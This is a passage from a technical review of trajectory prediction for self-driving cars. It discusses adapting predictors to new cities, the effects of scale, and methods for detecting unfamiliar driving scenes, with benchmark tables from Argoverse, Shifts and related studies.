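Training on wrong forecasts would reinforce the model's mistakes, so the method keeps only forecasts that stay similar from one pass through the data to the next. It treats each forecast as a vector of coordinates and requires the angle between the two vectors to be at most 30 degrees. The more confident of the two forecasts must also be in the upper half by confidence. The angle test ignores speed, so two forecasts of steady driving straight ahead, one covering 30 metres and the other 15, have an angle of zero between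 them. When Zhang and colleagues used the ordinary distance between forecasts instead of the angle, the final error of a single forecast rose from 4.45 to 4.68 metres.

The method was tested between the two cities of the original Argoverse dataset, which keeps sensors and map formats the same. Ye's lane coordinates and extra training on Bahari's altered roads were also tested. The figures are minimum final displacement error (minFDE).

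| Predictor and direction | No adaptation | Altered roads | Lane coordinates | Self-training | Trained in the test city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN, Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.67 m | 2.63 m | 2.58 m | 2.59 m | 1.49 m |
| LaneGCN, Pittsburgh to Miami | 4.82 m | 3.79 m | 3.68 m | 2.79 m | 1.42 m |
| HPNet, Miami to Pittsburgh | 2.28 m | 2.23 m | 2.39 m | 1.84 m | 1.22 m |
| HPNet, Pittsburgh to Miami | 3.89 m | 2.90 m | 3.12 m | 2.25 m | 1.35 m |

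Based on the last column, self-training removed 60 percent of the loss from Pittsburgh to Miami for LaneGCN and 65 percent for HPNet. In the other direction, it removed 7 percent for LaneGCN and 42 percent for HPNet. Lane coordinates removed about a third of the loss from Pittsburgh to Miami but very little from Miami to Pittsburgh, where they made HPNet slightly worse. The success of lane coordinates on the withheld clusters therefore carries over only partly to a new city, where traffic changes as well as the shape of the lanes.

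Most machine-learning tasks need data labeled by hand, but in trajectory prediction the rest of the recording provides the correct answer, which limits the need for self-training. Zhang and colleagues withhold the later positions, citing the cost of annotation, but the earlier positions need tracking too. Self-training is most useful where the tracks are too short to include the later positions, for example because vehicles soon disappear behind buildings.

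### More data and larger models

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report from Waymo, found that the performance of models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving improved as a power law of training compute, so each doubling of compute improved performance by roughly the same proportion. Extra compute helped most when model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) also found that larger models predicted better when they had enough training data, in a test that used Waymo data for both training and validation.

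These are gains in average performance, which may not extend to rare scenarios. The same is true of gains from pooling datasets. In their supplement, Messaoud and colleagues report results for training on 20 to 100 percent of nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo combined. As the share increased from 20 to 100 percent, Brier-FDE fell from 2.43 to 2.28 on nuScenes, from 2.31 to 2.02 on Argoverse 2 and from 2.28 to 2.04 on Waymo. But the training data always included all three datasets, so none was unseen.

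Pooling datasets can still help by adding scenarios that are rare in one of them, as it probably did for U-turns in Feng and colleagues' tests on nuScenes.

The splits by Navarro and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of model size on withheld scenes. The table gives the rise in minFDE, in metres, from familiar to withheld scenes.

| Predictor | Parameters | Unusual roads | Crowded scenes | Safety-relevant scenes |
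|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 0.93 m | 0.72 m | 0.59 m |
| SceneTransformer | 7.6 million | 0.68 m | 1.03 m | 0.31 m |
| Wayformer | 15.1 million | 0.22 m | 0.52 m | 0.24 m |
| MTR | 27.2 million | 0.25 m | 0.69 m | 0.34 m |

On unusual roads, the two largest models lost far less accuracy than the two smallest. In crowded scenes, however, MTR lost almost as much as AutoBot, which has one-eighteenth as many parameters. The four models also differ in design, and each result comes from a single training run, so size may not be the cause of these differences. In Yao's results on Argoverse 2 and Waymo, however, a polynomial-based predictor with 0.3 million parameters lost less accuracy than QCNet, which has 7.6 million.

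It is unknown whether scale narrows the gap in withheld scenarios. To find out, an experiment could train one design at several sizes, with and without a scenario such as roundabouts in its training data. It should also vary the amount and variety of data separately, since variety mattered more than amount in Uselis and colleagues' tests on images.

### What each method needs from the new scenario

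All the methods receive the usual tracks and map at prediction time, but they differ in what they require beforehand and in how unfamiliar their test scenes were. The last column compares minFDE with and without each method, except for the physics-guided model, which it compares with the best competitor.

| Method | Data needed in advance | What was new in the test | Change in minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
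| Lane coordinates | None | Clusters of road shapes | −3 to −9% (three strongest predictors) |
| Road boundaries | None | Left U-turns | −81%, probably on very few scenes |
| Physics-guided causal model | None | Datasets and cities | −4 and −16% |
| Router | None | Dataset | −14 and −45%, but much worse than MTR in a later study |
| Pretraining on hidden parts | None | Dataset | −18% |
| Self-training | Tracks without the later motion | City | −3 to −42% |

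Only the tests of lane coordinates and road boundaries withheld something close to a functional scenario from training. The gating network and difficulty head in *LongComp* also need no data from the new scenario. Stoler and colleagues tested them on withheld combinations and found small gains. The remaining tests changed only the city or the dataset.

A predictor can be fine-tuned if complete recordings from the new setting are available. After pretraining on Waymo, Messaoud's network had a minFDE of 2.07 metres on nuScenes without any nuScenes training. Training only the prompts and output layer on nuScenes reduced this to 1.89 metres, and training the whole network reduced it to 1.64 metres. The nuScenes training set has about 32,000 samples, but far fewer may be enough when the new situation is narrow, as with the 200 samples added in Winkelmann's simulation.

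Wang and colleagues propose in their survey that vehicles continuously store unfamiliar scenes and engineers add them to the next round of training. But repeated training can make a predictor less accurate in scenarios it learned earlier, as it did in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Training only prompts and an output layer keeps this damage from being permanent, because engineers can save the old versions of both and restore them when the car returns to familiar roads.

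## Detecting an unfamiliar scenario during operation

A vehicle can wait to see where other road users went before storing an unfamiliar scene for later training, as Wang and colleagues propose. To drive more carefully in that scene, it needs an earlier warning, because it can't check a full five-second forecast until five seconds later. At 10 metres per second, it has travelled 50 metres by then.

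During operation, a detector can score each scene using only the past tracks, the map and the predictor's internal features. The predictor's own uncertainty estimates are an unreliable sign that a scene is unfamiliar. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) describes many failures in unfamiliar conditions as silent, because the forecasts still look plausible and the estimated uncertainty does not rise.

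### AUROC

Researchers usually evaluate detectors of unfamiliar scenes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar scenes that trigger a warning against the share of familiar scenes that do, as the warning threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one.

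Suppose three unfamiliar scenes score 9, 6 and 3, and four familiar scenes score 7, 4, 2 and 1. Pairing each unfamiliar scene with each familiar one gives 12 pairs. The 9 is higher than all four familiar scores, the 6 is higher than three and the 3 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 75 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect detector gives 100 percent.

### The Shifts benchmark

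*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) provides the main test data, a benchmark of 600,000 driving scenes from the self-driving group of the Russian company Yandex. Each scene has 5 seconds of history and 5 seconds of future. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather. The test set has 36,804 scenes, of which 9,939 count as shifted because they come from Ann Arbor or Tel Aviv, or include rain, sleet or snow.

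The benchmark withholds some places and weather from the training data, but no manoeuvre or road type, so it counts a car driving straight along a quiet road in Ann Arbor as unfamiliar and a rare manoeuvre in dry Moscow as familiar. A detector that responded only to unusual traffic would therefore get a mediocre AUROC.

Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, found that a version of the predictor HiVT was less accurate on shifted scenes than on familiar ones. Its average displacement error (ADE), weighted across its forecasts, was 1.23 metres rather than 1.03. Without a model trained in the new conditions for comparison, it is unclear how much of this increase comes from the shifted scenes being harder to predict.

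### Forecasting the past

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, start from the idea that a predictor's training error behaves differently in unfamiliar scenes. Computing that error requires the future path, which isn't available during operation, so they substitute a forecast that can be checked against data the vehicle already has.

For Shifts, the method splits the 25 observed positions into the first 12 and the last 13. It stretches the first part to 25 positions by interpolation, because the predictor's encoder requires that length, and stretches the second part to the length of a normal forecast. The encoder condenses the first part and the surrounding scene into internal features, and a new decoder learns to forecast the second part from these features, using only the ordinary training scenes. Training the new decoder changes neither the encoder nor the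 original predictor's forecasts.

During operation, both halves of the past are available, so the vehicle can compute the decoder's error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ at once. The score is the size of its gradient with respect to $h$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer:

$$S = \lVert \nabla_{h}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \rVert_2$$

The gradient measures how much the error would change if $h$ changed slightly. Training has adjusted the decoder to familiar scenes, so the error on those scenes should be near a minimum and the gradient should be small. An unfamiliar scene should produce a larger gradient.

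The decoder predicts a spread $\sigma$ along with each position, which may explain why the gradient is more useful than the error itself. For a single coordinate that is off by $e$, the error measure is, up to a constant, $e^2/(2\sigma^2) + \ln\sigma$, and its gradient with respect to the predicted position has size $|e|/\sigma^2$. Two made-up scenes show the difference.

| Scene | $e$ | $\sigma$ | Error measure | Gradient |
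|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, with several likely outcomes | 2 m | 2 m | 1.19 | 0.5 |
| Unfamiliar, with an overconfident forecast | 1 m | 0.5 m | 1.31 | 4 |

The error measure hardly separates the two scenes, but the gradient is eight times as large in the second.

### Results for new cities and weather

On Shifts, the gradient score did much better than earlier methods.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
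| Average confidence of one network or of five | 50.9 to 52.8% |
| Density of internal features | 56.8% |
| Gradient from forecasting the past | 71.0% |

Malinin and colleagues' confidence scores, in the first row, were barely better than guessing, which they suggest is because the future is uncertain in nearly every scene, familiar or not. For example, a driver at a T-junction may turn either way in any city. The second row is Wiederer and colleagues' method, which fits six overlapping bell curves to the encoder's features in the training scenes and gives a high score to scenes whose features fall where those curves are low. De Vita and colleagues used the same encoder, so a better encoder cannot explain their gain.

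They also compared their task with two kinds of autoencoder, one that reconstructs the whole past track and one that fills in a randomly hidden half of it.

| Score | Autoencoder | Autoencoder with hidden positions | Forecasting the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error itself | 50.0% | 49.0% | 51.0% |
| Gradient, all parameters | 57.3% | 57.5% | 58.7% |
| Gradient, encoder's features | 56.3% | 56.1% | 60.2% |
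| Gradient, last layer | 50.6% | 50.5% | 71.3% |

The large gain appears only when forecasting is combined with the last-layer gradient. But the autoencoders minimise squared error and predict no spread, so their last-layer gradient contains little more than the size of the error. The advantage may come from the predicted spread rather than from forecasting. Testing an autoencoder that also predicts a spread would settle this.

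An AUROC of 71 percent still allows many false alarms. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar scenes follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the unfamiliar scenes would also flag 22 percent of the familiar ones, and one that catches 90 percent would flag 69 percent. If 10 scenes in 1,000 were unfamiliar, the first threshold would give 5 correct warnings and about 215 false ones.

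### Manoeuvres removed from Argoverse

In a second test, De Vita and colleagues removed groups of tracks from the original Argoverse training data, retrained HiVT on the rest and treated tracks like those removed as unfamiliar. This test is closer to an unseen functional scenario, because the training data lack a whole manoeuvre. The baselines were three standard outlier detectors applied to HiVT's internal features.

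| Removed from training | Kernel density estimation | One-class support vector machine | Isolation forest | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 56.1% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 70.3% |
| Tracks with above-median top speed | 70.8% | 61.6% | 65.4% | 79.2% |

The speed test changes only a parameter value, so the turns matter more here. The turn results look as good as those on Shifts but are less reliable. On Argoverse, the withheld tracks often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. If that is true of most pairs, an AUROC above 50 percent requires treating a small gradient as the warning sign. A vehicle would need labelled examples of unfamiliar scenes to know whether a small or a large gradient should trigger the warning.

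De Vita and colleagues suspect that training failed to converge after they removed so much data. The results also varied more between runs than they did on Shifts.

The rule for removing turns may have contributed. It adds up the cross products of successive steps along a track, which are positive for left turns and negative for right turns. Their size also grows with the square of the speed. At ten positions per second, a 90-degree left turn scores about 1.6 at 10 metres per second but only 0.4 at 5 metres per second. For the right-turn test, the paper's rule removes every track that scores below 1. Taken literally, this also removes straight driving and slow left turns, leaving an odd training set of only faster left turns.

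The score also covers only two seconds of past motion on Argoverse. If a car drives straight for those two seconds and then turns, the turn may barely affect the score.

The same method gave much higher figures in a simple driving simulator, where the task was to recognise an approaching collision one second ahead. The AUROC was 96.1 percent at intersections, 95.8 percent at roundabouts and 99.9 percent at merges. Each setting had its own detector, trained on collision-free driving there, so the test measured how well the method detects dangerous moments on familiar types of road.

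### Novelty and error

An unfamiliar scene can be easy to forecast, like the stopped car in Boston that Braat and colleagues' Singapore-trained predictor handled correctly, while large errors can occur in familiar scenes, for instance when a waiting car pulls out sooner than usual. Malinin and colleagues make the same point, so they also test whether a score identifies the forecasts with the largest errors.

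One way to test a score for detecting unfamiliar scenes is to sort the scenes by score and replace the forecasts with the true paths, starting with the highest scores. The average error falls as more forecasts are replaced, and it falls fastest if the score puts the worst forecasts first. A better score therefore gives a smaller area under the curve of average error against the fraction of forecasts replaced.

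Wiederer and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the forecast error from the encoder's features and compared it with their density score on both tasks.

| Score | AUROC for shifted scenes | Area under the error curve |
|---|---|---|
| Density of internal features | 56.8% | 0.440 |
| Estimated error | 52.3% | 0.232 |
| Random order | 50% | 0.536 |
| Perfect order for errors | – | 0.190 |

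The error estimate achieved 88 percent of the possible improvement over a random order, and the density score achieved 28 percent. But the error estimate hardly separated shifted scenes from familiar ones. It worked about equally well on both, with an area that was 43 percent of the random value on familiar scenes and 44 percent on shifted ones, although it was trained only on scenes from Moscow in dry weather. Shifts doesn't test road types missing from the training data, so how well the estimate would work on them is unknown.

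Similarly, in the benchmark's weather-forecasting task, disagreement between several models was the best sign of an unfamiliar climate, but their total predicted uncertainty was better for finding errors.

De Vita and colleagues do not report how well the gradient score ranks scenes by forecast error, so it is unclear from their 71 percent whether the scenes it flags are the ones with poor forecasts. *Observability-Aligned Evidential Masked Pretraining for Reliable VRU Motion Prediction* (2026), which covers vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, reports a moderate correlation between uncertainty and error on unfamiliar data, between 0.44 and 0.47 for the fine-tuned models.

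### Recognising scenes that will go wrong

*Self-Evaluation of Trajectory Predictors for Autonomous Driving* (Karle, Furtner and Lienkamp, 2024) describes an earlier method that judges scenes directly by expected prediction error. It combines three predictors with a selector network. One predictor assumes constant velocity, one uses the road user's own track and an image of the road, and one adds neighbouring road users to those inputs. Before any predictor runs, the selector picks the one it rates best for the scene, or rejects the scene as "invalid" if it predicts that all three will exceed an error limit of 0.62 metres.

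The selector works like the switch between a network and a rule in *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble*, but it can also choose neither. It is trained on scenes where the errors of all three predictors are available.

Karle's dissertation, *A Generic Framework for Motion Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2024), gives the fullest account. On 34,063 test scenes from CommonRoad, a library of recorded and synthetic traffic, the selector rejected 17 percent. It accepted 13.1 percent of the scenes in which every predictor failed, and wrongly rejected 2.3 percent of the others. When constant velocity was the only predictor, the selector judged 95 percent of scenes correctly from the road image alone.

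Karle and colleagues report a misprediction rate of 2.00 percent, compared with 21.83 percent for a benchmark predictor, a reduction of 90.8 percent. Much of this reduction comes from leaving out hard cases, because the 2.00 percent covers only the scenes their method accepted, while the benchmark could not reject any. Of the remaining mispredictions, 56 percent involved road users who were standing still when the forecast began, so their past motion did not show when they would set off.

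These rates do not apply to unseen functional scenarios. Karle split the scenarios at random, so the selector had trained on the same mix of roads it was tested on, and on examples of the failures it had to recognise. A selector trained without roundabouts would have no examples of how the predictors fail there. Withholding all roundabouts from training and then testing on them would show whether the selector rejects them or picks a predictor with high confidence.

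### Watching errors as they arrive

Other detectors monitor forecast errors once the true paths are known. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) uses a cumulative sum, which triggers a warning after a run of bad forecasts but not after a single one. In a simplified version, the detector subtracts 1.5 metres from each new error and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. Errors of 1, 3, 1, 3 and 3 metres give totals of 0, 1.5, 1, 2.5 and 4, so a threshold of 3 triggers a warning at the fifth error.

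A fixed threshold works poorly because prediction errors vary even in familiar traffic. Guo and Su found a low-error and a high-error mode in three datasets. The high-error mode made up 5.9 to 42.3 percent of cases. In the sequence they show, the number of road users, their speeds and the map did not clearly indicate when the mode switched. Their detector therefore estimates the current mode and adjusts its threshold accordingly.

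The detector reached an AUROC of 93 percent with one predictor and 95 percent with another. These figures are not comparable with the 71 percent on Shifts, because the detector uses the actual prediction errors and the unfamiliar data consist of tracks deliberately altered to mislead the predictor. The warning also comes later, on average 8.2 time steps after the change when the detector was given the post-change error distribution in advance, and 12.4 when it was not.

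### What a vehicle can do with a warning

Malinin and colleagues suggest that the vehicle drive more cautiously in an unfamiliar scenario or ask a remote operator for help. Karle proposes more cautious planner settings, a shorter forecast, or planning around every position that another road user could physically reach. Shortening the forecast from five seconds to four reduced the misprediction rate in accepted scenes from 2.00 to 1.25 percent, but it also leaves the planner less time to react to events beyond those four seconds.

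False alarms are also a problem, since a car that slows down without reason holds up traffic and may surprise the driver behind. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) reduce unnecessary warnings by calculating how a forecast error affects the cost of the vehicle's plan. Their monitor is meant to flag only failures that would harm the vehicle's driving. An error in predicting the path of a car that is moving away would then matter less than a smaller error for a cyclist ahead.

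Wiederer and colleagues leave open how a planner should use their two scores, and Guo and Su leave fallback manoeuvres to future work. A closed-loop test on a road type withheld from training, run with and without the warnings, would show whether the warnings prevent more collisions than they cause through unnecessary braking.
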